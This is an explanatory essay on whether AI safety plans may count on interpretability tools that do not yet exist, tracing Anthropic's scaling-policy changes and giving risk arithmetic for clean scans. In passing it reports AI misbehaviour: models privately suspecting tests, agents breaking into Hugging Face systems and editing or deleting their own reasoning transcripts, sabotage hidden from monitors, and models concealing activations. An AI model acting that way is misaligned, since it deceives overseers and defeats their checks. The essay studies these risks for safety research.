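# Should safety plans rely on interpretability tools that do not yet exist?

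## What does it mean for a safety plan to rely on a tool that does not exist?

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers call it mechanistic when they aim to reverse-engineer those computations. Developers and governments want it for safety because a model's behaviour in tests may not show how it will act later. Some plans for keeping advanced AI safe count on interpretability tools more reliable than any that exist. Whether that is reasonable depends on what "count on" means, because the phrase covers commitments with very different consequences.

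### What interpretability tries to read

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Text enters as lists of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers using the model's weights, which are values fixed in training. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and a neuron is a small unit that produces one of them. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed list of numbers and adds the result to a running total that later layers use.

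Activations carry a great deal of information about what a model is computing, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that the raw numbers are opaque to people. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that stand for something a person could name, such as the colour orange. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work into decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking whether the description holds.

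Researchers disagree even about whether a network must be decomposed before it can be interpreted. They once found a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. On that view, researchers have to separate the concepts first, usually by training a second model to approximate the original. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now argues that the field misread this evidence. He reports that after ordinary improvements in design, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of an image model are easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap likewise argue that neurons in language models are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. If they are right, safety tools could work without the second model, which is prone to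 error, but knowing what each neuron responds to is still far from knowing what the whole model is trying to do.

A newer method, described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), does not use the parts list. It trains one copy of a model to put an activation into words, and another copy to rebuild the activation from those words alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the better the score. The explanations are in plain English, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in this training directly rewards them for being faithful to the model.

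### Why passing the tests is not enough

Hidden misalignment means aims or tendencies that a model's developers did not intend and that do not show up in their tests. A trustworthy model gives the same answers as one that behaves well because it recognises a test, so more tests of the same sort will not tell them apart. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Deception Team at FAR.AI, 2026) concludes that without reliable detection of deception, nobody can trust an evaluation to show a model's real dispositions.

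Anthropic has some evidence that models notice when they are being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the plain-English explanations showed signs that the model suspected a test 16% of the time, though it never said so. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of coding problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. The tool that produced these figures sometimes invents things, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The gap between tests and ordinary use is harder to dismiss, since random errors should appear in both. But the tool may have been responding to how artificial the test material looked rather than to anything the model had concluded.

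The two approaches are usually called black-box and white-box methods (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Black-box methods use only a model's outputs and the reasoning that many models write down before they answer, while white-box methods inspect the activations directly. Black-box methods take fewer resources and are more familiar, but Lindsey expects them to work less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than its predecessors did. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), by testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds a similar trend, with many of the properties that let an overseer catch a misbehaving agent weakening, some faster than the testers had expected.

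A model can also tamper with its own written reasoning. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Investigators worked largely from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) highlights a finding by the evaluator METR that the agents had researched how to spoof, edit or delete those transcripts, and had altered parts of roughly 7% of the ones METR evaluated. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations.

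### Where interpretability would enter a safety case

A safety plan is a developer's or government's stated account of how it will keep AI risk acceptable as models grow more capable. A safety case, which is narrower, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use. Safety cases come from older industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) traces their growing prominence in the policies of leading AI developers and in international research agendas. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the justification at the heart of a safety case as claims, argument and evidence. An interpretability tool's findings would be part of that evidence. A forecast that somebody will build the tool is evidence about the progress of research,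 but not about the system awaiting approval.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might make into four kinds. It requires a safety case to show that the probability of the AI systems causing a catastrophe over a stated period of use is below a threshold, such as 0.1%.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Where interpretability would enter |
|---|---|---|
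| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions | It has no stated role. The evidence is failure at test tasks, even after extra training to succeed at them |
| Control | The system could not cause a catastrophe given the restrictions and monitoring around it | A monitor reads activations for dangerous plans, and the developer shuts the system down if it finds any |
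| Trustworthiness | The system could cause a catastrophe but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended | Researchers show that the model is not faking good behaviour, or find out whether it believes its actions are harmless |
| Deference | AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system safe | Researchers show that the advisers' stated judgments match what they internally believe |

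Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models improve. An inability argument is enough for a weak model. Once a model is clearly capable of harm, the developer must use one of the other three arguments, which are the ones that involve interpretability. So plans for models more capable than today's are the most likely to need the missing tool.

Some arguments that a model is not faking good behaviour would need advances in interpretability that they thought would likely take years. They rated interpretability weak to moderate on practicality and written reasoning strong, so written reasoning was the natural thing to use in the meantime. The findings of Lindsey and of Taylor and colleagues are relevant here because, if written reasoning becomes less informative, a developer who planned to use it until interpretability was ready will need interpretability sooner.

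### Four kinds of reliance

In the mildest kind of reliance, a developer funds interpretability research hoping it will produce a useful tool, but meanwhile bases every decision on safeguards that already work. If the research produces no tool, the developer has lost money and researchers' time.

Waiting is a stronger commitment. The developer promises not to train or release some future model until the tool exists and works, even if that means never. Engineers call such a stage a hold point, which the project may not pass until somebody has delivered specified evidence and a reviewer has accepted it. Anthropic's recent pause in general releases is an example, though the company is waiting for safety and security measures in general (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

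Credit is the amount by which a developer lowers the estimated risk in a safety argument because of a safeguard. It is advance credit if the safeguard does not exist yet, and a developer who relies on it goes ahead without waiting for the safeguard. Suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe over a system's life, expects a future tool to remove nine-tenths of that risk, and writes 0.1% in the safety case, which meets the threshold in Clymer and colleagues' example. Until the tool arrives, people face ten times the hourly or daily risk that the document implies, and if it never arrives, the risk over the system's life is 1%.

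The last kind is an irreversible step that makes sense only if the tool is eventually built. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example, because anyone can keep a copy.

Of these, only advance credit and irreversible steps put safety at stake if the tool never appears. A developer who hoped or waited has released nothing that it could not already justify. But a developer who took advance credit has a system in use that would have failed its own safety case without that credit, and one who took an irreversible step has released a danger that it cannot recall.

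That conclusion depends on two conditions. Hoping for the tool is harmless only if the developer has not neglected a less exciting safeguard to pursue it, and waiting for the tool is harmless only while the developer keeps its promise to wait. A company that drops its hold point under commercial pressure and says the tool is nearly ready is now relying on advance credit, regardless of its published policy.

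Relying on a tool before it exists is also easier to limit than an irreversible step such as publishing a model's weights, which cannot be recalled. Clymer and colleagues propose that each safety case cover a fixed period, with auditors checking throughout that it still holds and withdrawing certification as soon as evidence undermines it. Under such a rule, a developer whose tool is late has to stop or make a new safety case, and the public bears the extra risk for months instead of indefinitely.

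### Three ways a tool can be missing

"The tool does not exist" can describe three situations, and they call for different work.

A tool may be absent altogether. For example, nobody has a method that can establish that no dangerous reasoning is going on anywhere inside a large model. This is hard because, as Clymer and colleagues noted, a clean result may only mean that the method was too coarse to detect such reasoning. Building such a tool requires discoveries, and nobody can reliably predict when those will happen.

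A tool may also exist but be unvalidated. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, defines validity as how well a tool "actually measures what it claims to measure". Testing that requires ground truth, or independent knowledge of the right answer. If one of Anthropic's plain-English explanations mentions a phrase that was never in the text, a researcher can find the error by checking the text, but if it describes the model's private reasoning, there may be nothing to check it against.

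This form of absence is the most likely to fool a developer, because the tool produces output that looks like evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews reports that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations even of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. One remedy is to build models for which the right answer is known. Clymer and colleagues suggest training one model to misbehave on a narrow set of inputs and another to be more consistently benign, then asking developers to tell them apart using only inputs on which both behave the same.

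Finally, researchers may have validated a tool only on smaller or older models than the one in question. Anthropic tested its explanations against a hidden motive it had planted in a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, and has since used the method in audits of the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It calls the planted motive a toy version of misalignment and says it tries to corroborate the tool's output by other means. Henry quotes a December 2025 warning from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over long chains of thought. A good result for one version of a tool also does not show that the next version will do as well. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that training such a tool for longer could make it worse at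 some auditing tasks.

### Four invented sentences

The distinctions are easiest to test on the kind of language that safety plans use. None of these sentences comes from a real plan.

A developer might write in its safety plan, "We will spend a tenth of our research budget on finding out how models represent goals." The developer is hoping for a tool that does not yet exist, but is not relying on it, because no estimate of risk depends on it.

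If a company promises not to release its next model until outside auditors confirm that the deception detector it validated on the current one still works, it is waiting for a tool that has been validated only on an older model. The promise covers only release, so the company could still train the new model and use it internally. Clymer and colleagues count internal use as a deployment that needs its own safety case.

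Suppose a developer says, "We will publish the weights now, since tools for spotting dangerous modified copies should be ready before anyone can make one." The developer is taking an irreversible step because it expects a tool that does not yet exist. If the forecast is off by a year, the developer can't undo the release.

It is hard to tell whether a safety plan relies on a future tool when the developer writes, "We will use the model internally this year under our existing monitoring, and our interpretability tools will add further assurance as they mature." "Further" suggests that the monitoring is enough by itself and that the clause about interpretability only expresses a hope. But the developer may have approved the model because the two together seemed enough, in which case the plan gives an unvalidated tool credit in advance without saying so. A reviewer can check by removing the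 interpretability clause and asking for the risk estimate again. If the estimate still meets the threshold, the clause was only a hope, but if the developer cannot produce one, the reviewer should treat it as advance credit. Producing the estimate will take some work because, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges, the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

The developer can switch the model off at any time, but the work it has done during the year remains, so the decision is less reversible than it looks. Barrett and colleagues describe this problem at an imaginary robotics company that uses an AI agent to write product code. By the time anyone withdraws the agent, some of its code is already in robots that customers have bought. A model that spends the year writing the training code for its successor raises the same problem, and to that extent the fourth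 sentence also describes an irreversible step.

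## Which AI safety plans have counted on future interpretability?

Anthropic has a long public record of planning around interpretability, but its commitments have weakened over three years. In 2023 it promised to stop training stronger models whenever it could not make them safe enough, and suggested that it might need interpretability to show that they were safe enough. It gave up that promise in February 2026. Eight months later it retired a goal that called for interpretability to reveal what its other tests could not. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also given interpretability a supporting role in their plans.

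### A promise to wait

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. It put Claude 2, Anthropic's latest model at the time, at level 2, for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were still too unreliable to matter much. A level 3 model would make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely or show a limited ability to act on its own. Anthropic left level 4 undefined but guessed that it would include models able to copy themselves and resist shutdown in the real world.

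Each level came with safeguards, but Anthropic did not yet know what those for level 4 would be. When it announced the policy, Anthropic wrote that they might include methods that were "unsolved research problems today", such as using interpretability to show, from a model's mechanisms, that the model was unlikely to do certain catastrophic things. The policy's rough sketch of level 4 called for enough progress in interpretability, alignment training and evaluation to make an "affirmative case". This required positive evidence that a model would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe, not just a failure to find signs of danger. Anthropic acknowledged that such evidence was generally out of reach at the time.

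Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to meet the safeguards. It would test for the next level's dangers every three months, and also each time "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Anthropic aimed for the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin before the real threshold. If a test triggered and the safeguards for holding such a model were not ready, Anthropic would stop training while it worked out how dangerous the model was.

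Under this promise, a developer must stop building stronger models until it solves the safety problems. Anthropic thought the promise would also speed up the research, because solving those problems would be the only way to continue.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company only loosely to interpretability, which was just an example of a method that could meet the requirement. The company's board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic. Anthropic warned from the start that its ideas about the higher safety levels were speculative and that the final version would probably look little like them.

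### A bet with a fallback

A year later, Sam Bowman, a senior researcher at Anthropic, published *The Checklist* (2024), his own view of what a leading developer would have to get done, including what Anthropic might do if interpretability fell short. He said that none of it was a firm commitment by the company. He described deep work on mechanistic interpretability as one of the main research bets that distinguished Anthropic. The most ambitious aim was to prove, roughly speaking, that a model has some property. Bowman thought that even lesser successes could supply some of the most trustworthy parts of a safety case. Anthropic researchers published a sketch of such a case later that year.

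But Bowman called the best outcome unlikely, and listed the evidence he expected to use without it. Experts would try to break the safeguards, and automated systems would search for inputs that made the model misbehave. Researchers would also deliberately train models to behave badly and study how the risks grow with model size. So for the models of the next few years, Bowman hoped for interpretability but did not rely on it. He also wanted Anthropic to prepare for a pause of unknown length, which he admitted could threaten its survival as a business.

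Bowman's plan relied more on future science in its later stages. Before AI became broadly superhuman, he wrote, developers would have to completely solve the core problems of alignment, or something almost as difficult. He expected AI systems to do much of that research. If adequate safeguards existed by the time superhuman models arrived, it would probably be because AI had sped up the work on them. One commenter objected that Bowman had named no concrete line of research that might produce a complete solution, and thought that the few plausible ones would probably fail. That objection applies to more than interpretability, because a developer with a fallback for each method it is unsure of can still be counting on someone to find a method that works.

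### A safety assessment that did without it

By 2025, Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case once a model became good enough at AI research, but no longer tied that case to interpretability. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) quotes the policy as requiring evidence about the model's capabilities and alignment, an account of safeguards such as monitoring, and the overall reasoning.

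Anthropic's report was a practice run on Claude Opus 4, which had not reached the threshold. It covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that the model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic (2025) states in the full report that it did not use tools that examine the model's internals "in any significant way".

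The case depended largely on what Opus 4 could not do. The model often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes, and it was bad at hiding what it was doing. In one test, researchers gave it a harmless main task and a harmful side task to complete without alerting a monitor. When allowed to reason in writing first, it mentioned the side task every time. Anthropic also cited evidence from more than a dozen kinds of behavioural test, hundreds of hours of human testing, its experience with similar earlier models, and incomplete monitoring of the model's use inside the company.

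Anthropic did not rely on future interpretability tools here, but it hoped they would later give firmer assurance against models that deliberately undermine their own evaluations. It also wrote that if it had not already released a model built in a broadly similar way, it would have wanted more evidence from the model's internals to rule out that the model was hiding its abilities.

Anthropic listed ten projects that could strengthen the case in the short term, and none was a tool for reading hidden aims from a model's activations. Most were better monitoring, better tests or stricter checks on code and training data. Anthropic estimated that automatically monitoring most internal use could cut the risk more than tenfold if the monitor could also stop the model. The list shows where the company expected to find extra safety soon, but because it covered only short-term projects, it does not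 show that Anthropic had lost faith in interpretability.

A case that depends on a model's weaknesses goes out of date quickly. Before finishing the report, Anthropic released two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which were more likely to notice that they were being tested. Anthropic said that the report's reasoning did not straightforwardly apply to them, and that models in the fairly near future might be able to deliberately subvert many of its assessments.

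### The end of the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with version 3, a complete rewrite. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the safeguards that Anthropic plans to put in place whatever its competitors do, and separately lists what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry list unilaterally.

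Anthropic's own list includes a plan to carry out alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" once its models can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The industry list calls for a strong argument that such models do not have dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In 2023, Anthropic promised to wait until it could make that argument, and interpretability was one possible way to make it. The company now plans to use interpretability but no longer promises to wait for the result.

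Some firmer commitments remain, but they depend on what competitors do. In version 3.4 of the policy (2026), Anthropic says that while it believes it has a significant lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It has also made commitments meant to keep it in line with the industry list when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following it too.

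Anthropic (2026) explained the change in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*. The company had found it much harder than expected to tell when a model crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Some of the safeguards for higher levels, such as security good enough to keep out the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. The policy itself also argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace.

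Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release models when its own arguments persuaded it that the benefits exceeded the risks. He added that it had changed requirements when they became inconvenient. In a follow-up post, he accused the company of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, but credited it for breaking them openly rather than silently later.

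*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposing view that Anthropic never irrevocably committed itself. It argues that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding.

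The right to revise a policy is a good reply to the charge of breaking a contract, but it does not help anyone who was relying on the pause to keep them safe. The dispute also matters outside Anthropic, because GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) credits such company policies with providing a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic says it softened its commitments partly because the science of measuring dangerous abilities was not ready. It does not give slow progress in interpretability as a reason. The timing does suggest that the affirmative case was becoming urgent. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3, Anthropic reported on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold that would require such a case, but that this was increasingly difficult to establish with confidence. The timing does not prove a motive,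 and Anthropic published a sabotage report for Opus 4.6 anyway.

Under Version 3, a developer whose tool is late can still proceed by publishing a higher estimate of the risk and arguing that the benefits justify it. Anthropic's risk reports must now include such a judgment, and if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the Trust must both approve. This is more honest than giving credit for a tool that does not yet exist, because outsiders can see the estimate. But publishing the estimate makes the people exposed to the risk safer only if somebody acts on it.

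Anthropic gave up its duty to pause, but a later revision made clear that it was still free to do so. It has since paused general releases of its advanced models, as Eadicicco reported.

### The goal that Anthropic retired

Version 3 also required Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of dated goals that were not hard commitments but on which it would openly grade itself. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records the one that involved interpretability, which was titled "Upholding Claude's Constitution" and due by 1 October 2026. The constitution is the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants its models to behave.

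Anthropic set a goal of assessing each significantly more capable model before releasing it to the public. It aimed to use interpretability to get "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", and to check its methods on models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. It was only moderately confident of achieving the interpretability parts of the goal, but highly confident of achieving the rest. It also warned that applying interpretability techniques to a new frontier model might take too long to finish before the initial release date.

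The goal was weaker for models used only inside the company. Anthropic could allow temporary use before it had finished the assessment, and expected that it usually would. So even if Anthropic had met this goal, a new model might have written some of the company's code before anyone had finished examining the model's internals.

On 19 October 2026 Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form", saying it wanted to think about which goals were most effective for alignment. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards, the documents that describe each new model, included interpretability evidence. It had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than intended.

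That is progress from the pilot report, in which interpretability had no significant role. But the goal was for interpretability to add something that behavioural tests missed, and Anthropic did not say in its closing note whether it had. The same day, Anthropic closed another goal that had a clear pass mark, which was to build an automated system at least as good at getting past its biological weapons safeguards as all the outside participants in its bug bounty. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. Readers can tell from this that Anthropic met that goal, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it met the interpretability goal, because it never specified how much extra signal would count as meaningful.

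Retiring the goal also left the policy's interpretability commitment without a detailed version. Version 3.4, from July, still includes the phrase about meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability, but according to a footnote, the company's list only summarises commitments made elsewhere. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic still expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits consistently by the time AI can automate research, which it thinks could plausibly happen as soon as early 2027, but the roadmap no longer has a dated goal for alignment.

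### How much do current decisions depend on it?

Anthropic's 2026 reports use interpretability alongside a good deal of other evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and described four general claims behind its conclusion. One is that Anthropic's current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with coherent dangerous goals. Another is that Anthropic looked for such goals in Opus 4.6 using interpretability, simulated scenarios, monitoring of real use and testing by outsiders, and found no evidence of them. Anthropic also claims that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from this kind of assessment.

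Without interpretability, three other kinds of evidence would still support the claim that Anthropic found no dangerous goals, and the claims about training and concealment would remain. The pilot report reached a similar conclusion about an earlier model without significant help from interpretability. Interpretability therefore probably adds some confidence to current decisions without settling them. Counting claims is a crude measure, since one piece of evidence can matter more than several others.

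The other reports support the same conclusion. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument partly on experience with earlier models, what training rewards, and how difficult researchers have found it to produce subtly misaligned models even on purpose. Anthropic's April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview considers how well the model can reason without leaving a readable trace, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively.

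These are the abilities to watch, because much of the other evidence depends on the claim that a model cannot hide its aims. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic did not believe that the model was deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence. If it concludes otherwise about a later model, good behaviour in tests will be much weaker evidence, and interpretability could become the main support for the safety case. Anthropic would then need far better interpretability tools than its present ones, which the case can currently do without.

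Mowshowitz, a harsh critic, reviewed the August edition in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports. His reason was that Anthropic was revealing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In July 2023, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced OpenAI's superalignment plan, which gave their team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team would build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use many copies of it to do the rest of the work. To check whether that system was trustworthy, they planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and use automated interpretability to look for problems inside the model. They would also train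 misaligned models on purpose to see whether these checks caught them.

Interpretability was therefore one of several checks on a machine that also did not exist yet. The plan was unusually well funded, but it was still a hope, since Sutskever and Leike admitted that success was not guaranteed and the plan did not make any model's release depend on it. Less than a year after the plan began, in May 2024, both men left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to products. Because OpenAI had made no promise to withdraw, it did not have to rewrite a policy and defend the change, as Anthropic did when it gave up its hold point.

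Google DeepMind gave interpretability a smaller role. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues proposed two main defences against misaligned AI. Developers should train the model well, with AI systems helping people to judge its work, and should also monitor and restrict it in case the training fails. Shah, Irpan and colleagues hoped that interpretability could make both defences more effective, but developers could still use them without it.

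In the February 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, Google DeepMind proposed automated monitoring to catch models reasoning about how to undermine human control. The company did not expect this to remain sufficient for much stronger models, and said it was researching what to do about those. If the monitor reads written reasoning, the trends reported by Lindsey and by Taylor and colleagues will weaken it. If a model becomes too capable for the monitor before a replacement is ready, Google DeepMind will have to hold the model back, accept more risk, or claim a safeguard it does not have.

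## How good must an interpretability tool be before a safety case can use it?

A developer that relied on interpretability alone to rule out hidden misalignment would probably need a tool that misses fewer than one dangerous model in a hundred. It would also have to show that the tool meets that standard, which may be harder. Anthropic ran into both problems when it tried to write such a safety case in 2024.

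### The 2024 sketch

In November 2024 Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, in which Roger Grosse outlined three arguments a developer might make about a model capable of sabotage. (ASL-4 is the fourth safety level in Anthropic's policy.) One relies on restricting and monitoring the model, another on showing that its training did not reward deception, and the third on mechanistic interpretability. Grosse presented them as hypothetical examples, not company policy.

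The interpretability argument depends on finding features that reveal bad intentions. Researchers would look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second model that learns to break activations down into features. Goldowsky-Dill explains in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* that the plan sorts these features into high and medium concern. High-concern features, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never appear in ordinary use. Medium-concern features matter only in some contexts. Deception, for example, is fine when a user has asked the model to play a shady car salesman. The developer would monitor both kinds while people used the model, and if high-concern features appeared more than a handful of times, the developer would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.

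Grosse's imaginary developer concludes that the model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine its oversight without setting off the monitor and prompting a detailed review. This conclusion is much stronger than the claim that certain features tend to accompany sabotage, because it means that sabotage cannot happen without those features.

To support the claim, Grosse supposes that the developer already has some impressive results. In this scenario, researchers have switched off features in deliberately misaligned test models and seen the sabotage stop. They have also adjusted features to check whether the model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is testing it. One team has built misaligned models, such as ones that misbehave only after a trigger, and another team has used the monitoring tools to catch them.

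Nobody could establish several of the premises. The most basic is that researchers can find the high-concern features. A sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its training data, and Goldowsky-Dill points out that high-concern features should rarely occur in normal use. Researchers could instead record activations while the model reads transcripts of harmful behaviour, or induce it to misbehave, but they would have to hope that the same features appear when the model chooses sabotage on its own. One of the people who wrote the sketch replied that this was an open problem and might not be achievable.

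Monitoring even a good feature may miss sabotage that other features produce. In *Anthropic Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked why experiments on test models should give strong evidence, since some unknown combination of features might produce the same behaviour. Another reader would be more than 80% confident of catching any particular attempt only if researchers found, without much searching, a feature that was necessary for sabotage in a diverse and realistic set of test models, and thought they were unlikely to find one.

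Grosse also assumes that a model could not work out, without practice, how to hide its activations from the monitor. He wrote that this would take implausible abilities, but that a real safety case would have to justify the assumption and that he did not have a clear idea how to do that. A reader suggested that researchers start by asking Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge as inactive as possible, and testing whether larger models do this better.

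The published conclusion was that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". A year later, after Anthropic had written its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) described constraints in real deployments that the hypothetical exercises had missed.

### What a clean scan is worth

Grosse's developer monitors its model continuously, but the arithmetic is easier for a single scan before release. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has hidden misalignment. Its tool misses 20% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones.

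Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be misaligned, and the tool would pass 20 of them. It would also pass 855 of the 900 sound ones. So 20 of the 875 models with clean scans would be misaligned, which is about 2.3%. In general, if *p* is the prior chance of misalignment, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate:

chance of misalignment after a clean scan = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

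The scan has cut the estimated risk by more than three-quarters, to 2.3%, but that is still far above the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues used as an example threshold. To reach 0.1%, the miss rate would have to fall to about 0.86%. Reducing false alarms would hardly help, since eliminating them would only lower the risk to 2.2%.

An alarm from the same tool would be more informative. The tool would flag 80 misaligned models and 45 sound ones, so an alarm would raise the estimated chance of misalignment from 10% to 64%. A tool much too weak to clear a model can still give a developer good reason to stop and investigate.

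The developer also has to show that the miss rate is as low as it says. The simplest evidence is a run of misaligned test models with no misses. If the true miss rate were *m*, the chance of getting through *n* independent tests without a miss would be (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below *m*, the developer needs that chance to be no more than 5%, which gives:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *m*)

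Testing for a miss rate of 0.86% takes about 350 test models, or about 550 if the tool misses one.

A developer can try to measure the miss and false alarm rates, but the other inputs are assumptions. The 10% prior is a judgement, and the 0.1% threshold is a policy choice. Using that threshold here means counting every misaligned model as a catastrophe, which is stricter than Clymer and colleagues' rule. The 95% confidence level is a convention, and a different statistical approach would require fewer tests. Someone who began by treating every possible miss rate as equally likely would expect a rate of 0.86% after about 115 tests without a miss. The formula also holds only if the test models are independent of one another and resemble the real danger.

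The prior makes the biggest difference, as the table shows for the same false alarm rate.

| Prior chance of misalignment | Chance after a clean scan, if the tool misses 20% | Miss rate needed to reach 0.1% | Test models needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 9.4% | 31 |
| 3% | 0.6% | 3.1% | 96 |
| 10% | 2.3% | 0.86% | 349 |
| 30% | 8.3% | 0.22% | 1,349 |

So a developer with strong independent reasons to trust its model can use a mediocre tool. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* makes a similar calculation about scheming, in which a model deliberately deceives its developers to pursue its own aims. Going from a 3% chance of scheming to a 0.25% risk of existential catastrophe requires further evidence that is about 13 times more likely if the model is safe than if it is not. A scan with a 5% false alarm rate would provide that evidence if it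 missed no more than about 7% of schemers, and testing it on 40 models could establish that miss rate. But the essay treats 3% as an optimistic starting point and gives only about a 15% chance that the other evidence will be that favorable.

Existing collections of test models are too small for the harder cases. Grosse's sketch used three test models, and three successes cannot rule out a miss rate of 63% at the same level of confidence. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56. If those were independent, a tool that caught all of them would have shown a miss rate below about 5%. However, they all come from the same original model and share 14 planted behaviours, with four versions of each. If each behaviour counts as only one test, a perfect score would show a miss rate below about 19%, barely better than the tool in the example.

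Some test models may not have the flaw that researchers meant to plant. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 AuditBench models passed a check for their planted behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to bring it out, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did.

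### The ground-truth problem

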